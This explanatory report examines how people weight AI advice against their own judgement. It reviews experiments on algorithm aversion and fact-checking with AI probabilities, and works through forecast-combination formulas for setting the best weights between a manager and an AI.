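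Keeping a third of the weight on one's own forecast can make the final forecast less accurate. In some later rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri chose the enterprise AI's recommendation so that the average of the two AIs' numbers was exactly right. A participant who dropped her own forecast and weighted the two AIs equally would have made no error. In the rounds they used to test this policy, the final forecasts were off by 24.9 units on average. When they applied the weights from the earlier rounds, the weight participants kept on their own forecasts contributed about 21 units of error and the unequal weighting of the two AIs about 5, although the two can partly cancel out. Participants had no way of knowing that the average was exactly right, so it was not foolish to keep some weight on their own forecasts.

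### Advice that people have to ask for

These weights apply to advice already on the screen. At work, people often have to open a program or write a question first, and many may not bother. In another part of the City Manager Game, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a code within a few seconds. They got it in 51 percent of rounds when the code had four characters. When the code had ten characters and they had eight seconds to type it, they got it in 20 percent, although they tried in 42 percent. The codes got longer as the game went on, so tiredness may explain part of the decline.

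The averages again combine people who behaved very differently. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice in the ten rounds that required a code, and three obtained it every time. In the two rounds with four-character codes, 28 participants obtained it in neither, 29 in both, and 12 in just one. If everyone had had the same 51 percent chance in each round, about 34 would have obtained it in just one.

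An AI's influence over a series of decisions depends on how often people consult it and how far they then move towards its advice. If employees consult an AI in half of their decisions and move 41 percent of the way when they do, its average weight across all the decisions is about 20 percent. An experiment that shows everyone the advice would put the weight at 41 percent, because it doesn't measure how often people choose to consult the AI.

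### Undervaluing the AI or overrating oneself

Someone who moves too little towards an AI's advice may underrate the AI or overrate her own judgement. The weight of advice is the same in both cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used a fact-checking experiment to tell them apart.

In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned more for accuracy. Next to each statement they saw the probability that it was true according to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model among the best available in mid-2024. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities and explained this to the participants.

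Participants judged 73.5 percent of the statements correctly. If they had always copied the AI's answer, they would have judged 73.3 percent correctly. These figures are nearly equal only because participants did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. They were right 62 percent of the time when the AI's probability was close to 50 percent, compared with 50 percent for the AI, but they would have done better by following the AI when its probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent.

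To find out why participants did not follow the AI more, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know how good the participants' own information was. In a second stage, new participants judged some statements without seeing the AI's probability, and the researchers compared their answers with the truth. If only 70 percent of the statements that people rated at 90 percent are true, then a rating of 90 percent corresponds to a 70 percent chance of being true. The researchers then estimated how people combined information of this quality with the AI's probability when they saw both, and compared the result with Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining pieces of evidence. A person who responds more strongly to her own information than the theorem prescribes is overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "AI neglect" for responding too weakly to the AI's probability.

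A simplified version of their model uses log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

log-odds of final answer = b × log-odds from AI + c × log-odds from own information

Under Bayes' theorem, b (the weight on the AI) and c (the weight on one's own judgment) should both be 1 if half of all statements are true and the two pieces of information are independent. The better source doesn't need a larger weight, because its probabilities are already further from 50 percent. The fact-checkers' values were 0.8 for b and 1.6 for c, so they gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own judgment far too much.

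Suppose the AI gives a 70 percent probability that a statement is true, while the participant's own information implies 35 percent. The table shows her final answer under the participants' rule, under Bayes' theorem, and after correcting each error separately.

| Rule | b | c | Final probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 1 | 1 | 56% | True |
| Participants | 0.8 | 1.6 | 42% | False |
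| AI neglect corrected | 1 | 1.6 | 46% | False |
| Overconfidence corrected | 0.8 | 1 | 51% | True |

Overconfidence also accounted for most of the lost accuracy in the full analysis. Participants could have gained 2.2 percentage points of accuracy by following Bayes' theorem. Correcting overconfidence would have gained them 1.7 points, and correcting AI neglect only 0.1. The overconfidence is also visible in their first-stage answers, where 29 percent of the statements they called certainly false were true, and 16 percent of those they called certainly true were false.

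Professional radiologists seem to have the opposite problem. In an earlier study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists' values were 0.26 for the AI's information and 0.87 for their own, so they weighed their own about right but greatly undervalued the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. Both groups gave their own information at least twice the weight they gave the AI's, so someone who saw only the low weight on the AI might conclude that they had the same attitude towards it. Telling the fact-checkers more about how good the AI is would probably have helped them little, because their opinion of it was already nearly right.

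The fact-checkers may have thought well of the AI simply because they had learned in advance that its probabilities were reliable and saw the correct answer after every statement. People who use AI at work often have neither kind of information. The decomposition also relies on strong assumptions, including that everyone combines the two sources by the same rule, and the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

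Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100 percent than when it was 50 percent. Some of this is sensible, since there is less to gain from checking a statement that is almost certainly true. But participants also followed the AI too little on these statements, and gave too much weight to what they thought they knew despite doing less research.

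People made less effort when shown the AI's probability, using outside sources for about 63 percent of statements instead of 69 percent. The accuracy of their own information fell by only 0.1 percentage points overall, too little to distinguish from no change, but by 2.7 points on statements to which the AI gave a probability below 25 percent. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40 percent.

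### Managers combining other people's forecasts

In most of these experiments, people first make their own estimate, so moving towards the AI's means giving up something they have worked on. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) argue in *Not So Averse After All* that researchers have often mistaken people's reluctance to give up their own estimates for algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better. They also argue that senior managers rarely make forecasts from raw data and usually combine forecasts that others have prepared.

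Their participants therefore made no first estimate. In the first experiment, 138 people with business experience played the head of finance in a company division and had to report a sales forecast to top management. A management accountant who regularly did this job had forecast growth of 4.2 percent. A second forecast, of 5.9 percent, came from an AI for some participants and from another management accountant for others. Participants also saw how accurate both sources had been in the past. In some groups the two had been equally accurate, and in others the second source's error had been less than half the first's.

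The average forecasts that participants reported imply how much weight they gave the second source. For example, if they reported 4.66 percent, they had moved (4.66 − 4.2) / (5.9 − 4.2) = 27 percent of the way from the first forecast to the second.

| Second source | Past accuracy | Average forecast reported | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Equal | 4.66% | 27% |
| AI | Better | 4.71% | 30% |
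| Human | Equal | 4.70% | 29% |
| Human | Better | 4.88% | 40% |

An equally accurate AI got 27 percent and a second accountant with the same record got 29 percent, and none of the differences between the four groups were statistically significant, so the AI's figure is not clear evidence of aversion to AI. Participants seem to have favoured the accountant who normally did the job, whether the alternative was an AI or another accountant. The second forecast was always higher, so they may also have preferred the first because it was more cautious.

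The experiment gives less support to the claim that people in other studies gave AI little weight because they were attached to their own first estimates. Participants here had no estimate of their own, yet they still gave the AI only about 30 percent weight, no more than in many experiments where people do have one. A direct test would randomly assign some participants to make their own forecast first.

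Kotzian and colleagues found one possible sign of bias against the AI. Participants rated the two sources' past performance on a seven-point scale. When the second source had the better record, its rating rose by 0.46 points if it was human and by 0.21 if it was an AI. Only the increase for the human was statistically significant, and only at a lenient 10 percent threshold. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, so this does not establish that the increases differ. In a second experiment with 204 participants and a larger gap in past accuracy, participants noticed the better record more readily, but their view of it again affected their forecasts only when the second source was human. Explaining how the second forecast was produced made no significant difference for either source.

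Trust did not predict how much weight participants gave the second source once the researchers controlled for how accurate participants thought it was. Participants who thought a source was more accurate also trusted it much more, so any separate effect of trust would be hard to detect in a sample of this size. That may be why the result seems to conflict with the surveys of business students, in which trust and stated weight were strongly correlated.

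Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial Overreliance on AI-Augmented Decision-Making Processes*, concluded that executives relied too much on AI-based advice when deciding on investment in research and development. This is compatible with the low weights in the forecasting experiments, because the right weight depends on how good the AI is. A weight of 30 percent is probably too low for an AI that makes less than half the error of the competing accountant.

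### Whether the combination beats the better party

If people gave AI advice the right weight, a person with an AI should do at least as well as either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, tested this by pooling 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The losses were mainly in tasks where people decided between options, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

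People and AI together usually did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Low weights on advice would produce this pattern. A person who moves 40 percent of the way towards a much better adviser's estimate will improve on her own estimate but still be less accurate than the adviser.

The fact-checking experiment fits this description. The table gives accuracy in its second stage, next to that of the AI alone.

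| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 68.9% |
| Person sees the AI's probability and decides | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI's answer stands when it is confident; a person decides the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| AI's answer stands when it is confident; a person decides the rest and sees its probability | 74.9% |

In this experiment, having people decide the uncertain statements and the AI decide the rest, with no option to overrule it, worked better than letting people weigh the AI's advice on every statement. Once the statements were divided, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. Both divided arrangements beat the AI alone, so people's knowledge still helped.

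The experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web access, the new model judged 86.4 percent of a sample of the statements correctly on its own. People who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would judge 83.0 percent correctly, more than three percentage points lower than the model alone. With GPT-4o, people who made the final decision judged 74.1 percent of the same sample correctly, slightly more than the AI's 73.3 percent on its own.

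The best arrangement would still leave 13.9 percent of the statements to people, but its accuracy would be 86.7 percent, hardly more than the AI's alone. The researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

These figures assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model exactly as participants did in 2024. People who have since grown used to better AI might follow it more closely, which would reduce the loss. They might also check its answers less, and so contribute less on statements where the AI is unsure.

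## What share theory recommends for a known record

The warranted weight, the share that makes a joint decision most accurate, comes from a formula that statisticians developed for combining forecasts. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger traffic, using each set's past errors to set its weight. They objected to discarding the worse of two forecasts, because it nearly always contains some useful independent information. Clemen (1990), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and their contemporary Reid with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally.

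The same formula applies when one forecaster is a manager and the other is an AI. Suppose both predict the scores, from 0 to 100, that new employees will get in a review after one year. The manager's typical error is 10 points and the AI's is 7. Typical error means the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more than small ones. Suppose also that neither tends to guess too high or too low.

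### The best weight for a numerical estimate

If the AI has weight w and the manager has 1 − w, their joint error on any case is w times the AI's error plus (1 − w) times the manager's. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the average squared error that results over many cases. With h for the manager's typical error and a for the AI's, it is:

joint error² = w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rha

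The letter r stands for the error correlation. It is 0 if the two parties' errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together. Plotted against w, the joint error makes a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

2wa² − 2(1 − w)h² + 2(1 − 2w)rha = 0

Solving for w gives the formula for the AI's warranted weight:

w = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

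If the errors are unrelated, this simplifies to h² / (h² + a²). In the example, the AI should get 100 / (100 + 49), or 67 percent of the weight.

| AI's decision weight | Typical joint error |
|---|---|
| 0% (manager alone) | 10.0 |
| 30% | 7.3 |
| 50% | 6.1 |
| 67% | 5.7 |
| 84% | 6.1 |
| 100% (AI alone) | 7.0 |

At the best weight, the joint error is smaller than the AI's own error, even though the manager is clearly the worse forecaster, because their errors partly cancel when one guesses too high and the other too low.

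With an AI weight of 30 percent, the joint error is 7.3, so a firm that used the 70/30 split would predict better by ignoring its manager. The same is true of any AI weight below 34 percent. The firm doesn't need to know the best weight very precisely, because any AI weight between 50 and 84 percent keeps the joint error at 6.1 or less.

A 30 percent weight would be right if a² were 7/3 of h², which means the AI's typical error is about 1.5 times the manager's. Managers who care only about accuracy and say an AI should have 30 percent are therefore answering as if they expected its errors to be that large. A 25 percent weight would be right if the AI's typical error were about 1.7 times the manager's.

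The formula assumes that neither party is biased. If the AI's predictions are 5 points too high on average, which a reasonably long track record would show, the firm should subtract 5 from each before combining predictions. The formula also treats guessing too high and guessing too low as equally bad. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research on combining forecasts, describes work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights can change a lot when one direction of error does more harm than the other and the errors are lopsided. This may apply to a firm that loses much more from a bad hire than from a missed good one.

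### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

Overlapping errors shift the weight towards the more accurate party. In the table, the typical errors stay at 10 and 7, and only the error correlation changes.

| Error correlation | Best AI weight | Joint error at best weight | Joint error at 50% | Joint error at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
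| 0.5 | 82% | 6.8 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.6 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the manager should still get 18 percent of the weight, but her input lowers the joint error only from 7.0 to 6.8. An even split now does worse than the AI alone. Once the correlation reaches 0.7, which is the AI's typical error divided by the manager's, adding her input no longer helps.

When the correlation between their errors is above 0.7, the formula gives the manager a negative weight. If the two usually err in the same direction and the manager errs further, a manager's estimate far above the AI's suggests that the AI's is also too high, so the firm should choose a figure below the AI's. In practice, few firms could defend using a manager's judgement in reverse, or would know the correlation well enough to try it. A firm that keeps all weights between 0 and 100 percent should use the AI's estimate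 alone.

The same effect raises the manager's share when she is the better forecaster. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the AI's weight should fall to 30 percent when its typical error is about 1.2 times hers. If the errors are unrelated, its typical error has to be about 1.5 times hers before its weight should be that low. So it can be correct to give a low weight to an AI that is nearly as good as the manager, as long as the two tend to be wrong about the same people.

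How much the errors overlap depends largely on what each party knows. Choudhary and colleagues distinguish information that an organisation can record and give to an AI, such as a CV, from information that only people have, such as an interviewer's impression of how a candidate behaved. They argue that combining the two parties' judgements makes most sense when there is enough of both kinds, as in recruitment. In dynamic pricing there is plenty of recorded data but little information that only people have, so people can add little to a good AI. For sales of a new product, the AI lacks useful data.

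If a firm has two people judging the same cases and wants to replace one with an AI, keeping the less accurate person can produce a smaller joint error. Suppose the AI's typical error is 7 points. One manager's typical error is 10 points, and her errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the AI's. Another manager's is 12 points, but his errors are uncorrelated with the AI's. With the best weights, the joint error is 6.9 points with the first manager and 6.0 with the second.

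### Yes-or-no decisions

In a yes-or-no decision there is no size of error to measure, only how often each party is right. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 how to weight votes in this situation. Each voter's weight should be the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the voter's accuracy. The result holds if voters err independently, the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight.

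Suppose the manager is right about 80 percent of applicants and the AI about 90 percent. Their weights are ln(4) = 1.39 and ln(9) = 2.20, or 39 and 61 percent of the total. With only two voters, the AI therefore decides every case on which they disagree.

If a second manager with 80 percent accuracy joins, the two managers' weights add up to 2.77, more than the AI's 2.20, so the managers should prevail when they both disagree with the AI. Any two of the three voters can then outvote the third, and the group is right 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the AI alone. The AI should overrule both managers only if its accuracy is above about 94 percent.

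A firm can do better still by setting separate weights for different kinds of case. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the AI was better on routine applications and the manager on career changers. If the firm weights them by overall accuracy, the AI decides every case and 86 decisions are correct. With separate weights, each decides the kind of case they are better at, and 92 are correct.

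The weight each party gets can also vary with its confidence in each case. If the AI gives a 75 percent probability that an applicant will do well, its log-odds are ln(3) = 1.10. If the manager is 60 percent sure that the applicant will do badly, hers are −0.41. The sum is 0.69, which corresponds to a 67 percent probability of success, so the firm hires the applicant. Had she been 90 percent sure, the sum would have been −1.10 and the firm would have rejected the applicant. Neither party has a larger fixed share, and whichever is more confident prevails. This again makes sense only if their probabilities are calibrated.

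Adding log-odds also requires the two parties to have separate evidence. If both put the chance of success at 70 percent for independent reasons, the combined probability is 84 percent, and averaging their estimates would give too low a figure. If both have only read the same CV, they share one piece of evidence, so the answer should stay near 70 percent, which is what averaging gives.

### How far a record should move the weight

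In practice nobody knows an AI's accuracy exactly. A firm that starts using one has some initial expectation, perhaps from how similar systems have done, and then sees a track record build up. A simple way to combine the two is to treat the initial expectation as if it were a number of past cases:

estimated accuracy = (prior correct + observed correct) / (prior cases + observed cases)

Suppose the firm's initial expectation counts as much as ten observed cases, seven of them correct. If the AI then gets 9 of its first 10 decisions right, the estimate becomes (7 + 9) / (10 + 10), or 80 percent. If it gets 90 of its first 100 right, the estimate becomes (7 + 90) / (10 + 100), or 88 percent. The success rate is 90 percent in both records, but the shorter one justifies a smaller change from the initial estimate of 70 percent.

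| Evidence about the AI | Estimated accuracy | AI's share of the log-odds weight, next to a manager who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial expectation only | 70% | 38% |
| 9 correct in 10 | 80% | 50% |
| 90 correct in 100 | 88% | 59% |

A good record justifies giving the AI more weight, and how much more depends on the record's length as well as its success rate. The remaining uncertainty also shrinks, from about 9 percentage points either way after ten cases to about 3 after a hundred.

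The initial expectation strongly affects the estimate at first but soon has little effect. A more sceptical firm, whose expectation is worth five correct cases in ten, would estimate 70 percent after the short record, ten points below the first firm. After the long record it would estimate 86 percent, less than two points below. If two managers still disagree strongly about an AI's accuracy after seeing it handle hundreds of relevant cases, their disagreement probably doesn't come only from their initial expectations. One of them may doubt that the recorded cases resemble future ones, which can be a good reason to discount a record.

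The same calculation shows how much a single error should count. If the AI gets its next case wrong, the first firm's estimate falls from 80 to 76 percent with the short record, but only from 88.2 to 87.4 percent with the long one. Dropping an AI after one mistake in a hundred cases could make sense if the mistake revealed a serious flaw, but the small drop in the average would not justify it.

### Why equal weights often beat calculated ones

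For numerical estimates, the firm has to work out both parties' typical errors from their records, and short records give unreliable results. Suppose the manager and the AI are equally good and their errors are unrelated, so that the right weight for each is 50 percent. If the firm calculates the AI's weight from 20 cases each, the result will fall between about 28 and 72 percent 19 times out of 20. With 200 cases each, the range narrows to about 43 to 57 percent.

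A firm could therefore give its AI a 30 percent share and cite its data as the reason, even though the data reflected only luck. Another firm with the same AI and an equally good manager could just as easily arrive at 70 percent.

Economists faced this problem long before it arose with AI. Stock and Watson compared several ways of weighting economic forecasts. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that, in their results, combinations could do well compared with single models, but the best weighting schemes were often those that adjusted little or not at all to the data. Stock and Watson named this problem the forecast combination puzzle, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) quotes their description of it as "the repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods".

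The U-shaped curve explains much of the puzzle. Missing the best weight by a distance d raises the squared joint error by d² × (h² + a² − 2rha), whether the miss comes from chance variation in the data or from choosing 50 percent on principle. If the firm estimates the weight from separate past cases, equal weights are better whenever the estimate's typical sampling error is larger than the distance between the best weight and 50 percent.

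In the main example, the best weight is 67 percent, 17 points away from an even split. A weight calculated from 20 cases is typically off by about 10 points, so the firm should use it instead of an even split. If the AI's typical error were 9 instead of 7, the best weight would be 55 percent, only 5 points from an even split, and the firm would need records of about 90 cases each before the calculated weight was the better choice. This fits Smith and Wallis's finding, which *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* also reports, that a simple average can beat estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal.

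Claeskens and colleagues also point out that researchers derive the best weights as if they were fixed numbers, but then estimate them from data, often the same data that produced the forecasts. As a result, the combined forecast can be biased even if both original forecasts were unbiased, and it is not guaranteed to beat either of them.

Estimating the error correlation as well can make matters worse, because it is one more number to get wrong. Smith and Wallis concluded that people who use estimated weights should ignore correlations and use only the size of each party's errors. In the main example, if the true correlation is 0.5 and the firm ignores it, the firm gives the AI 67 percent of the weight instead of 82, which raises the joint error only slightly, from 6.82 to 6.95. Ignoring the correlation is more harmful when it is very high, because the firm would then keep giving weight to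 a party that has nothing to add.

Even large differences in weights may be hard to see in the results. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that two combinations of the same forecasts differ meaningfully only if their weights are surprisingly far apart, because the uncertainty in the forecasts can be larger than the effect of the weights. A manager who raises an AI's weight from 50 to 60 percent is unlikely to see an improvement over the next quarter, even if the change was right.

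The puzzle does not always hold. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that optimal weights become competitive again after a correction for serial dependence, where errors in one period are related to errors in the next. The correction could matter when a manager and an AI forecast the same sales figures every month, but much less in hiring, where one applicant has little to do with the next.

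### Half model, half manager

Equal weighting also has a long history in business. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared predictions from a simple statistical model with those of managers in five business forecasting situations. In all five, a combination of the two beat either one alone. On average, the combination's R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explained) was 0.09 higher than that of the better single source, an improvement of 16 percent. They then assessed the rule in their subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager", which needs no track record.

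That rule can be trusted only up to a point. If the two parties' errors are unrelated, an even split beats the better party as long as the worse party's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. In the main example the ratio is 1.4, and the joint error is 6.1, compared with 7 for the AI alone. If the AI improves until its typical error is 5, the ratio becomes 2. The even split then gives an error of 5.6, worse than the AI alone, while the best weight of 80 percent gives 4.5. The models of 1990 were simple, and a rule that suited them may give too little weight to an AI whose error is half the person's.

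Choudhary and colleagues did not test a rule. Their paper is theoretical, and it explains when averaging should help with an identity from the research on crowds:

error of the average = average error of the members − diversity

Both errors are squared, and diversity is the average squared distance of the members' estimates from their mean. In one of the paper's examples, two people estimate the length of a 5-metre pole as 5 and 6 metres. Their average of 5.5 has a squared error of 0.25, which is better than their average squared error of 0.5 but worse than the first person's perfect guess. An equal split therefore always has an average squared error at least as low as picking one of the two at random. This makes it useful to a firm that can't tell which party is better, and less attractive to one whose records make this clear.

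Choudhary and colleagues set three conditions for an ensemble of a person and an AI to have a good chance of beating both: each must do better than chance, the two must err differently, and each must judge the case before seeing the other's answer. Neither has to be accurate enough to be used alone, and the AI can be the weaker of the two. A manager who has already looked at the AI's score will tend to share its errors, which reduces the benefit of combining the two judgments.

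### Advice compared with independent judgements

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this independence helps by comparing two arrangements across ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. In the first arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the second, a person and the AI judge the case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but needs the second person only when the first person and the AI disagree.

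The independent arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled them. The advantage came from the cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed:

| When the person and the AI disagree | Person who sees the advice is right | Independent second person is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
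| AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. This protected them from bad advice, but they also missed most of the good advice. Because the AI was right more often than it was wrong, the second person's habit of siding with it helped overall.

The second column is also evidence that people and AI tend to get the same cases wrong. The second person was right 71 percent of the time when the AI was right but only 47 percent when it was wrong. If their errors were independent, the two rates would be equal. The formulas for independent voters therefore overestimate accuracy here. For two managers with 80 percent accuracy and an AI with 90, they give 92.8 percent. If the second manager broke ties only as well as the people in these datasets did, the figure would be about 88.5 percent, and the firm would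 do better to follow the AI alone.

On average, the independent arrangement was more accurate than people with advice, but only about as accurate as the AI alone. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. Based on the averages in the table, people alone were right in roughly 69 percent, people with advice in 73 or 74, and the independent arrangement in about 77. These are rough figures, and the datasets differed widely. The independent arrangement narrowed the gap where people with advice did worse than the AI and increased their lead where they did better.

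In the task of recognising fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people 51 percent. The independent arrangement had its largest advantage over advice on this task, but it still let two people who were almost guessing outvote a good AI. The log-odds weights would be 1.90 for the AI and 0.04 for each person, so the AI should have decided alone. The independent arrangement did worse in only three of 16 comparisons with AI explanations, all of them variants of this task in which people saw the AI's answer together with its accuracy or an explanation.

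An AI doesn't need to be far ahead for its advice to be worth more without the person. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, proved that an AI alone beats a person with AI advice when:

odds that the AI is right / odds that the person is right > share of wrong advice ignored / share of right advice ignored

When people first disagreed with the AI in the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, they ignored 80 percent of its wrong advice and 66 percent of its right advice, a ratio of about 1.2. At that ratio, if a person is right 80 percent of the time, the AI would need an accuracy of only about 83 percent to do better alone than the person does with its advice. This helps explain why, in pooled experiments, people with AI tend to do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

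The independent arrangement needed a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while advice needs only one person throughout. The comparison doesn't account for this extra work, and part of the gain may come from having another human opinion. The study also only simulated the arrangement, by pairing the answers of people who had judged the same cases without AI. Someone who knows she is breaking a tie between a colleague and an AI might take more care, or might try to guess which answer was the AI's.

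The accuracy of the person who breaks ties matters a lot. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the least accurate third did 17 points better than with AI advice when the second person came from the most accurate third. When the second person came from the least accurate third, people at every level of accuracy did slightly worse than with advice. A firm with one excellent recruiter would do well to reserve her for disputed cases.

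This arrangement requires no track record because every vote counts the same, so a new AI with ten checked decisions can be included as easily as one with ten thousand. But a firm with long records can sometimes see that equal votes are wrong. For example, two people who are each right 70 percent of the time have a combined log-odds weight of 1.69, so an AI that errs independently of them should overrule both once its accuracy is above about 84 percent.

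## Experiments in which people see the AI's record

People can give an AI less weight after watching it build a good record, even though a good record is a reason to give it more. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even if they had seen it forecast better than they did.

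In three of the five studies, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about a real former student, such as a test score and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank among classmates. In the other two, they predicted a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. A model made the same predictions from the same facts, and its average error was smaller than theirs in all five studies.

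In four of the studies, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw the model's forecasts, the second made or saw human forecasts, the third saw the model's forecasts and also made or saw human ones, and the fourth skipped this stage. The first three groups saw the right answer after each forecast, over 15 rounds when the forecasts were about students and 10 when they were about states. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus.

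| Task and human alternative | Average error of model and human | Fall in share choosing the model | Fall among those who saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 23.1 and 26.7 | 41 points | 33 points |
| States, own forecasts | 4.3 and 8.5 | 13 points | 10 points |
| States, own forecasts (larger repeat) | 4.4 and 8.3 | 16 points | 12 points |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 23.1 and 26.7 | 24 points | 17 points |

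Each fall is the difference between participants who saw both sets of forecasts and those who never saw the model's. The falls are estimated from the reported significance tests, assuming that about half of these participants chose the model. If the share was nearer 30 or 70 percent, the falls were slightly smaller. All except the 10-point fall are statistically significant.

Fifteen rounds can also give participants the wrong impression of which forecaster is better. In these studies, about a third of the participants who saw both the human's and the model's student forecasts saw the human do better, so they had some reason to reject the model. The fall is still present in the last column, which excludes them.

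Use of the model fell least where its lead over people was largest. In the airline task, the model's error was about half that of people, and its use fell by 13 to 16 points instead of 41. A large enough lead might prevent any fall, but the tasks and payment rules also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Lower confidence or more realistic expectations

Dietvorst and his co-authors conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants who had seen the algorithm's forecasts rated their confidence in it 0.17 to 0.55 points lower on a five-point scale than those who had not. Participants who had seen the human's forecasts rated their confidence in the human at most 0.18 points lower, although the human made larger errors.

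But participants had expected far too much of the model. In the first study, those who had seen no forecasts thought it would come within 5 percentiles of the truth for 47 percent of students, but it did so for about 18 percent. Participants who had watched it for 15 rounds were much closer, at 28 percent.

They had also expected too much of themselves. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected it to get 15 right, and those who had seen only their own expected to get 8. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got 2. Both expectations fell by about half, so there is no sign on this measure that participants judged the model more harshly than themselves.

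Losing confidence in the model was therefore partly a correction. Participants went wrong when they chose between the model's forecasts and the human's, because the weight a model deserves depends on how good it is compared with the person. If a manager halves her estimates of an AI's accuracy and her own, she has no reason to change the AI's share of the decision. Participants who had watched the model were about equally confident in its forecasts and the human's, and most people in that position chose the human's. They seem to have treated human judgement as the default and wanted a clear reason to give it up.

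The experiment also let participants give the model's forecasts only 0 or 100 percent of the weight, so someone who wanted to give them 60 percent couldn't. The 41-point fall in the share of people choosing the model therefore doesn't mean that a manager who can combine both forecasts would cut the model's weight by 41 points.

*Blame the machine?* describes an online experiment with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany that partly repeated the 2015 design. Participants could let an algorithm decide whether to promote or dismiss staff, and only some of them could test it first. They tended to delegate dismissals more readily than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they had been able to test the algorithm and on how much they trusted human and machine forecasts.

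### Letting people adjust the forecast

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal version 2018), participants predicted how high school students ranked on a mathematics test. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between the model's forecasts and their own for 20 students.

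An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that 32 percent of participants chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment on the same task, with 816 people recruited online, varied how much participants could adjust. The last column of the table shows the estimated average weight each group gave the model, counting people who rejected it as giving it no weight.

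| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it | Estimated average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0 | 47% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 | 52% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 | 61% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 | 63% |

The estimate relies on the first experiment, in which people who forecast without seeing the model's forecasts differed from them by 18.7 percentiles on average. Someone who adjusts the model's forecast by 5 percentiles, when she would otherwise have differed from it by 18.7, gives the model about 73 percent of the weight.

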